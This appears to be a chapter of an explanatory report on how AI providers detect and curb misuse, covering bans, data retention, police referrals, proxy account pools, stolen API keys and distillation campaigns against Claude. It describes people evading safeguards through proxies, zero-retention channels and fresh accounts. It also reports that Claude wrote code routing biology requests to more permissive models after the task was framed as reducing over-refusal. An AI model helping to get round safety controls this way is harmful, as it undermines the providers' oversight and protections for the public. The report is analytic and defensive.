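A classifier first detected the case when it blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Mosquitoes carry the virus, and it has no licensed treatment. Such research can help vaccine developers, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

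The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It sent their traffic through American servers to hide their location, and through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store requests and answers afterwards. But the platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through accounts outside that service. In those accounts, they described the scientists as customers and discussed how Anthropic's classifiers affected them.

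Anthropic states how confident it is in some of its attributions, meaning its conclusions about who is behind the accounts. In a separate surveillance case, it had high confidence that one actor controlled two groups of accounts but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor for Chinese government clients. In the chikungunya case, it withheld the names of the country and the institutions. It said the people involved were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm.

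Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the operation's traffic. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new names. The scientists continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. The platform's developer also changed it to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

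In the last two stages, Anthropic used what it had learned to improve its safeguards and informed governments and the other affected AI companies, which could then look for the same platform on their own services. This probably achieved more than the ban, which interrupted the operator only briefly.

### What bans achieve

Banning an account stops further help from the provider, but the user can still use what the model has already produced. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, built a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account and ended the design work, but the platform ran on local models in Mali and was unaffected.

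Most bans involve much less investigation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. The reversals amount to 3.3 per cent of the appeals and 0.12 per cent of the bans, but neither figure shows how often bans are mistaken. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each closure, while an honest user may give up or open another account. The number of wrongful bans could therefore be well above 1,700.

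### The study of 832 accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts for such activity but included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Its analysts matched each user's actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

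Users of 560 of the accounts (67.3 per cent) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement (working through a network after breaking in). But over the year, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 per cent, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

Anthropic also gave each user a risk score. The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

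The study found that some traditional signs of a dangerous attacker have become unreliable. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because the model can supply techniques that its user doesn't understand. The risk also didn't depend on whether someone used a chat window, the API or Claude Code. A state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic had disrupted by November 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk users. It received the maximum score of 100 because its operators had built a system in which the model carried out successive stages of an attack with little human input. To recognise such a system, an investigator needs to see how its requests fit together.

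### The misuse nobody caught

A study of banned accounts can describe only the people the provider caught. The rise from 33 to 56 per cent may mean that attackers became more dangerous, but better detection could produce the same figures even if the attackers did not change. In this invented example, the same numbers of low-risk and higher-risk attackers are active in both halves of the year.

| | First half | Second half |
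|---|---|---|
| Low-risk attackers active | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low-risk attackers caught | 400 | 400 |
| Higher-risk attackers active | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk attackers caught | 200 | 510 |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

The requirement for detail is another filter, and it makes careful users the most likely to be missing. Someone who used Claude for weeks leaves more evidence to study than someone who asked for one piece of malware, and someone whose text the provider never stored may leave almost none.

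A provider could learn more by having testers run disguised operations and counting how many its investigators find. Even this test would overestimate the investigators' success rate if the testers hid their operations less well than an intelligence service does.

The same problem affects Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Their stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, but some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, and by the end of August Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months, with an interruption in June.

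### Zero data retention

Many businesses don't want the provider to keep their text. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't retain requests or answers after processing them, and that its staff can't review them. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but no record remains afterward to compare with the next one.

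Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules make exceptions to the promise for flagged content, material that the company must keep for legal reasons, and some products that need stored data to work.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for any traffic to these models. Customers could keep their old terms by staying with older models. The rule changed nothing for people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

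A zero-retention customer that tries to use one of the covered models gets an error message. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that an administrator can switch on storage for one workspace, a separate area within the customer's account, without changing the others. A law firm could then use Fable for its website and an older model for its clients' files. This limits how much of the firm's data is stored, but it also means the firm can't use the best model for the work where it might value it most.

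Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company says it won't train models on the data.

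A 30-day retention window is more useful for investigating a burst of attempts than a slow project. If an attacker sends one relevant request a week and nothing triggers a flag, the logs never contain more than five of these requests, because the first is deleted before the sixth arrives.

### The argument from biology

Anthropic's September report uses its biological cases to argue for retaining data. It says that researchers with links to "state actors of concern" routinely evade Anthropic's controls, and it lists "ZDR abuse" (abuse of zero data retention) among their methods. It concludes that safe access to advanced biological help requires information about accounts and institutions, as well as the basic visibility that stored data provides.

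The chikungunya platform partly supports this. Its operator used zero retention to hide the scientists' questions, and the investigators learned much of what they knew from accounts where the text was available. After the bans, the scientists continued through the zero-retention channel. Anthropic could also tell that the virus research had advanced beyond a funding proposal, because Claude had helped edit the results.

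But the June rule would not have covered this platform, because the biological cases involved other Claude models, for which zero retention is still available. The rule protects against misuse of the most capable models, where the possible harm is greater, but the route used in Anthropic's own example is still available.

Investigators can't determine a scientist's intent from stored text. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In two of the cases it published, researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, and the biology classifier allowed most of the work, as it was designed to. Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

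### Customers object

Anthropic lost business because of the June rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many companies declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, would not run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), Microsoft restricted internal use, and banks, hospitals and law firms had particular difficulty with the rule.

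OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule on 19 August, when it reaffirmed zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. Within about two weeks, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after discussions with more than 100 business customers.

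Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still requires 30-day data retention by default for all six Fable and Mythos models. Until eligible customers can move to the new system, they may use the three Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. This option doesn't extend to the Mythos models, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

| Arrangement | Where the provider's monitoring finds the text | Can it compare requests over time? |
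|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | On Anthropic's or the cloud company's servers | Yes |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere, once the model has answered, apart from the exceptions | No |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In cloud storage that the customer controls | Yes, with automated monitoring |
| Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | Yes, and OpenAI receives only a label for the type of activity |

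### Monitoring without staff access

The two new systems try to detect misuse without the provider's employees seeing any of the customer's text. The provider's software examines the customer's traffic over time for suspicious patterns. Under Anthropic's version, the customer can hold the encryption keys and decide who reviews flagged activity.

Software still has to read the text to judge it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise about what employees can see from a promise about what the company's systems can see. When the companies announced their plans, neither had explained how its software would read data that the company said it couldn't see, or published an independent audit. OpenAI's developer documentation now includes the system as an option and requires customers who combine it with zero retention to set up storage they control.

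How well customer-controlled monitoring works depends on who is misusing the model. Anthropic gave the theft of business customers' credentials as one reason for retaining data. A company whose key has been stolen wants to find the thief, so it has good reason to investigate a warning, but the operator of the chikungunya platform would have ignored one. When the customer is dishonest, the system helps only if it sends the provider enough information to act on, and a label alone may not justify closing a large company's account.

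### Objections beyond the contract

Businesses got Anthropic to soften its rule in less than three months. People with personal accounts have no comparable bargaining power, and they often tell a chatbot more intimate things than companies do.

An intruder might also steal stored text, or a court might demand it. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their text.

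The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, compares chat logs with private email. EFF argues that police should need a warrant to get the logs, and that AI companies should resist unlawful bulk demands and publish how many government requests they receive. These safeguards cover requests from the authorities, but not what a provider should do when its own staff read something alarming.

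Many users dislike the idea that a provider might give their conversations to the police without being asked. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed that reviewers could refer threats against others to the police. OpenAI has since faced more anger and dozens of lawsuits because it did not refer a threat.

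### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. WFTV, an American television station, reported that 25 people were injured.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on 21 February that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral, according to the Associated Press (2026).

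O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but, from what they could see at the time, did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

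After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. Closing an account after a threat of violence can therefore make it harder for the provider to tell whether the person is still dangerous, because it loses track of conversations that might make this clearer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

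The parents of a girl whom the attacker had critically wounded sued OpenAI in March, alleging that the company knew of plans for a mass attack. On 2 September, people who had been at the shooting filed 30 complaints in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province sued in California later that month, arguing that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

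Whether a call would have been enough depends on what the attacker had written and what the police could lawfully have done about it eight months before the shooting. The Government of British Columbia (2026) refers to threats made on the platform, while OpenAI says it saw no imminent plan. The conversations might settle that disagreement, but Weichel (2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI has refused to hand them over. OpenAI has said it is cooperating with the police investigation.

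### When to tell the police

OpenAI has changed its criteria for notifying the police. Its April statement says it does so when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it under the new rules.

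O'Leary said that experts had begun helping OpenAI refine the criteria several months before the letter, so the work probably started before the attack. The new criteria could help with an old case only if someone reviewed it again. OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence, which were far fewer than its total user accounts.

With looser criteria, a provider reports more attackers to the police, but also more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose that 120 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning a serious attack. A strict rule might refer 600 people, including 30 of the attackers, while a looser one might refer 12,000, including 80. The looser rule would find 50 more attackers, but it would also send the police the names and private conversations of 11,350 more harmless people. The figures for attackers and referrals are invented, because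 no provider has published the real ones.

The harm done by a mistaken report depends on how the police respond. A quiet check may do little, but sending armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, or who is mentally ill, could do a great deal. Fear of being reported may also stop people from talking about violent thoughts at all, including some the chatbot might have persuaded to get help.

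OpenAI has some options short of calling the police. When reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversation, it can notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, without showing them the conversation. As of April, it also planned to let adults name a trusted contact. These measures suit users who may be in danger better than users who threaten others, since the intended victim may be a relative.

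Images of child sexual abuse are easier to handle than violent conversations because a match with a known image is strong evidence by itself. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the second half of 2025. With a violent conversation, reviewers have to judge what somebody will do, and two careful reviewers could disagree.

The law on when companies must report chatbot users is unsettled. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, says in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether the American law protecting websites from liability for users' posts also covers chatbots. She expects lawsuits to define the responsibility to report. *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets* (Newman, 2026) describes a debate over how companies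 should treat users' plans for violence and their medical secrets. A Canadian government bill would require crisis protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*.

A report to the police is most useful if it identifies the right person. If the request came through a reseller or a stolen API key, the provider's records identify the reseller or the key's owner, not the person who sent it.

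## Resale, stolen credentials and copying a model through its answers

Bans, usage limits and investigations all act on accounts, so they work best when each account belongs to one person or company. But a reseller may run thousands of accounts for people unknown to the provider, and a thief may use an honest customer's account. Closing these accounts may not stop the people who used them. Anthropic and the US government say that rival developers have also used such accounts to collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own models on them.

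### Account pools

Some intermediaries buy access to hosted models openly and resell it for a small fee. Grey-market proxy services, often called "transfer stations", instead run account pools, which are large sets of accounts that the operator opens under false names or gets from thieves. The service forwards each customer's request through one of these accounts and returns the answer. 字母榜 (2026), in *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨*, puts the price of pooled access at 5 to 30 per cent of the official price.

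The operator can charge so little because it often hasn't paid full price. Some accounts run on free credit, and others are ordinary subscriptions that the operator splits among many customers. Many buyers are not criminals. They may live where the provider doesn't sell, or lack a payment method it accepts. Regional bans therefore help create a market that attackers also use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once, spread over Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. If a provider closed 5 per cent of the accounts in a network that size every day, the operator would need 1,000 new ones a day to replace them. A program with a supply of email addresses and card numbers could open that many without much work from a person.

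Each account in a pool also handles requests from unrelated customers. One account may carry a student's essay, a programmer's bug and part of an attack within the same hour, so its history is a poor guide to what any one customer is doing. Closing the account penalizes all of them but doesn't stop the attacker, whose next request goes through another account.

Customers of these services take risks too. 字母榜 describes two academic studies. *Real Money, Fake Models* compared resellers' APIs with the official ones and found performance up to 47 per cent worse. The resellers' models failed 46 per cent of its fingerprint tests, which use a model's answers to check whether it is the one advertised. 字母榜 blames the poor performance on resellers that ration computing and rewrite requests, but the failed tests suggest that some also substitute a cheaper model. *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid services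 and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal decoy passwords for Amazon's cloud, and one took cryptocurrency.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

An API key works for anyone who has it. In September 2026, Anthropic described how criminals had gathered keys and passwords on a large scale. It suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets the developers had left inside. The criminals also stole a company's AI keys by breaking into its software suppliers.

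An attacker used one of those keys for about three weeks. During that time, the group broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit it had already breached. One member also kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from an established customer with a record of paying its bills. Checking the account holder's identity wouldn't help, because the account holder is real. The provider can look for requests from a new location or for an unfamiliar kind of work, but a business customer's requests may come from many servers and employees, and its work changes whenever it launches a product.

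The customer might not notice the theft from its bill. If a company normally spends $50,000 a month and a thief uses $100 a day, three weeks of theft adds only about 4 per cent to a month's spending. Keys that expire weekly would limit each theft to seven days, unless the thief still had access to the supplier and could take the replacement. Once someone notices the theft, the provider can cancel the stolen key without closing the customer's account.

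### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many requests, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. For a request *x* and an answer made of tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

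Here *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token adds 4.6 to the loss if the student gives it a 1 per cent chance, and 0.1 if the student gives it a 90 per cent chance. After enough examples, the student also gives answers similar to the teacher's for requests that were not in the training data.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. 林 (2026) explains in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that DeepSeek used its R1 model's answers to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and that its licence lets others distil R1 too. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its models.

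Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Guarding the weights and limiting how fast data can leave their servers don't help, because the distiller takes only the model's answers, which the service is meant to send out.

The student also doesn't automatically get the teacher's safeguards. The classifiers stay on the provider's servers, and the student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer leaves refusals in the training data or adds safety training. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, nobody can monitor or withdraw the copies. But distillation doesn't reproduce the whole teacher, because the student learns only from the answers its developer collected, and how much it can learn depends on its size and earlier training.

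Safeguards on particular subjects can limit what a distiller collects. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to collect Fable 5's cybersecurity answers but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

Blocking one subject may not be enough. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models became more useful for dangerous biological and cybersecurity work even when the answers they were trained on contained little about either. General reasoning helps with almost any task, so the result is plausible, but Anthropic has not said how large the effect was.

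### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

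The totals in Anthropic's September report were much larger, although they cover different periods. The daily averages make them easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
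| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high. Anthropic may have measured DeepSeek during an unusually busy two weeks.

In June, Anthropic had given US senators a smaller figure for Alibaba of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) dates these exchanges to between 22 April and 5 June. If both of Anthropic's counts are right and complete, there were at least 122 million more exchanges in the eight weeks to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba greatly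 increased its use of Claude after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

Some developers got Claude's answers without sending requests of their own. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' conversations. MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax to set up a proxy service. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

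### What one account shows

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programming agent that sends a request every ten seconds would send that many in under two and a half hours. Xiaomi and Moonshot used each account far less.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
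|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Z.AI, reasoning extraction | About 770,000 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in total to Z.AI in the same ten days. If they all came through the same 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 exchanges a day, more than Alibaba's average at its peak.

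A daily limit strict enough to stop Moonshot's average account would make the service useless to ordinary customers, since someone asking for help with homework could easily send more than six messages a day. A limit of 430 exchanges a day would have forced Alibaba to double its number of accounts, which costs money but is feasible for a company of its size.

Patterns across accounts reveal more than single requests do. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic also gives an example of a request, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set.

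Repetition can also be innocent. A shop might ask a model to sort 100,000 customer reviews with the same instructions, and a researcher might test it with thousands of similar questions. Neither has a reason to spread the work over hundreds of accounts with invented owners, so repetition is much stronger evidence when there are also signs that one hidden operator controls many accounts.

### Users whose requests went elsewhere

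Anthropic says that Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, but Moonshot silently forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, mostly to Claude Opus models.

One customer was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. The engineer's requests contained code and working login details from several Chinese businesses. Another customer, whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about one person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally.

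According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same. It picked out people who used its models through other companies' programming tools and relayed some of their requests to Claude. The relayed requests exposed the plans for a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme and working login details for a Russian government database.

Xiaomi answered its users with its own model and later replayed their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. The conversations were in at least a dozen languages and included names, contact details and company information from hundreds of people. Many of these people had used Xiaomi's models through platforms popular in Europe and the United States, though Anthropic has no indication that Americans' data was exposed.

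A customer may choose a Chinese service to keep its files away from American companies. Secretly relaying its requests to a second provider defeats that purpose and puts the text under terms the customer never saw. If the first company had promised not to store requests, that would be of little use once it had sent them to another. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying. 林 advises companies to ask a supplier which company processes their requests, and to remove working passwords from anything they use to test a service.

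Relaying can also mislead people about how good a model is. If Claude answers a question that a customer asked Kimi, the customer gives Moonshot credit for Anthropic's work. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what share of its traffic the 300,000 requests represented. Tests on the published weights avoid this problem because the tester knows which model is running.

### Replies to the accusations

Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg's questions, which arrived outside office hours. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had received no answer from Alibaba when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In the article, Tian Feng calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says the whole industry uses distillation. Tian is a former head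 of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also later accused.

The Chinese government has defended the companies. In July, it insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September, the commerce ministry said American officials' charges had no basis in fact or law, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported. The ministry also accused the United States of double standards and of politicising a normal technique, according to Now財經's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

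Distillation is a normal technique, but that doesn't rebut the accusation that companies used false accounts and stolen cards or passed on their customers' data. In July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly defended the value of learning through distillation but said that companies should answer for breaches of privacy or contract.

The charge of double standards is stronger. American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Many people online had little sympathy when Anthropic complained that others had copied Claude.

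This objection weakens Anthropic's claim to have been wronged, but it doesn't affect the safety argument. A distilled model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not the developer of the original model paid for the books used to train it. The objection does give outsiders a reason to separate the companies' safety arguments from their interest in keeping competitors behind.

### How much distillation helps

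Three American security agencies have made the strongest claims about the benefit of distillation. In a joint advisory published in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), they call it the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say it makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company took.

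The advisory is not very precise about dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. The list may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1.

Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July, the US official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers said that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

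The timing limits what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, about five weeks before Moonshot opened access to K3, and withdrew it for part of that time. Its answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model earlier. Older Claude models could have contributed for longer. The agencies list several of them as sources for Moonshot's training data, and Anthropic says most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus.

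DeepSeek's small models show that distillation can work well when the developer controls both teacher and student. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has given no figures and has an interest in the result.

A fair test would train two copies of the same student model, one with the teacher model's answers and one without, and compare them. The accused companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could try it with an open-weight student and a hosted teacher, though providers' bans on using their models' answers to train substitutes may rule this out. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the Chinese models' progress came from copied answers and how much from their developers' own research and computing.

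### Defences against pooled accounts and copying

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. In February, it identified some operators by matching details of their requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But an organisation can prepare for a mass ban. After Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one proxy network can serve several rivals at once.

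Anthropic uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract training data, and it blocks the requests and bans the accounts when it is confident. It also requires some suspicious accounts to pass an identity check. It has tightened verification for education, security research and start-up programmes, which fraudsters had often used to open accounts.

Another defence makes the answers less useful for training. Before replying, Claude writes out intermediate reasoning, which is valuable to a distiller because it shows how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Some distillers try to make the model reveal reasoning that the service normally hides. Claude now gives users a summary of this reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 new API accounts can't change the earlier parts of a conversation on which the reasoning depends. The summary also makes it harder for honest users to check where an answer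 went wrong.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly changing the answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil a distiller's training set without revealing which accounts the provider has found. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and might use them in a product or a medical study. A banned customer would at least know that something was wrong. Providers would need much stronger evidence for secret changes than for an ordinary refusal, and would have to rule them out where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

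The agencies also advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions used far more than one person would normally need. They want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their findings, because a distiller can spread its requests across companies so that each sees only a small part. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing makes it harder for a distiller to move from one provider to another, but a mistaken report could also count against an honest customer at every provider that receives it.

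None of these measures stops a developer from buying old transcripts. To prevent that, the provider has to control what its intermediaries do with their customers' conversations.

### Approval for intermediaries

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required approval for intermediaries such as model routers, which send requests to different models, and AI gateways, which manage access for other software. Apps that don't need approval must still follow the rest of the usage policies.

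Approved intermediaries must investigate suspected misuse, coordinate enforcement across their services and have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). 字母榜 takes this to mean that a user banned by one reseller should not be able to return through another. Resellers can also attach a "Safety ID" to each customer's requests, which lets OpenAI tell customers apart without learning who they are and act against one of them instead of cutting off everyone who shares the reseller's key.

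The same policies forbid using OpenAI's models or their answers to train substitutes. OpenAI's stated safety concern is that training on the answers can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. The ban also covers people who prepare data or score answers for someone else's training, so a reseller can't avoid it by selling transcripts to a developer. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this part as clarifying existing restrictions.

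字母榜 also sees commercial motives. Cheap account pools take sales from OpenAI, and approving resellers gives OpenAI influence over their prices and customer information. Approval could also protect large, well-organised resellers from smaller ones. The article names OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models through one interface, as the company best placed to get approval. Many of these services also sell Anthropic's and Google's models and make switching easy, so OpenAI now decides whether companies that help its customers move to competitors may sell its models.

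The rule is hardest on services that promise anonymity. B.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, let users sign in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, and had more than two million of them by early July. It would struggle to investigate misuse without knowing more about them. 字母榜 expects B.ai either to change substantially or to give up OpenAI's models. OpenAI can't rely on a reseller that is unable to recognise returning banned customers, though some users may want anonymity for good reasons.

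Operators of stolen account pools already break the rules, so they are unlikely to apply for approval. But the requirement should make enforcement simpler, because unapproved resale is now itself a violation and OpenAI can cut off the service without first proving that the reseller's customers are doing harm. When a reseller does apply, OpenAI has to find out who controls it, which may be difficult if the applicant is a shell company like MiniMax's.

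## Updating, rolling back and withdrawing a model in use

A provider can change the model itself, as well as control who uses it through bans and approval rules. Users get the new version with their next request, without installing anything.

### What a provider can change

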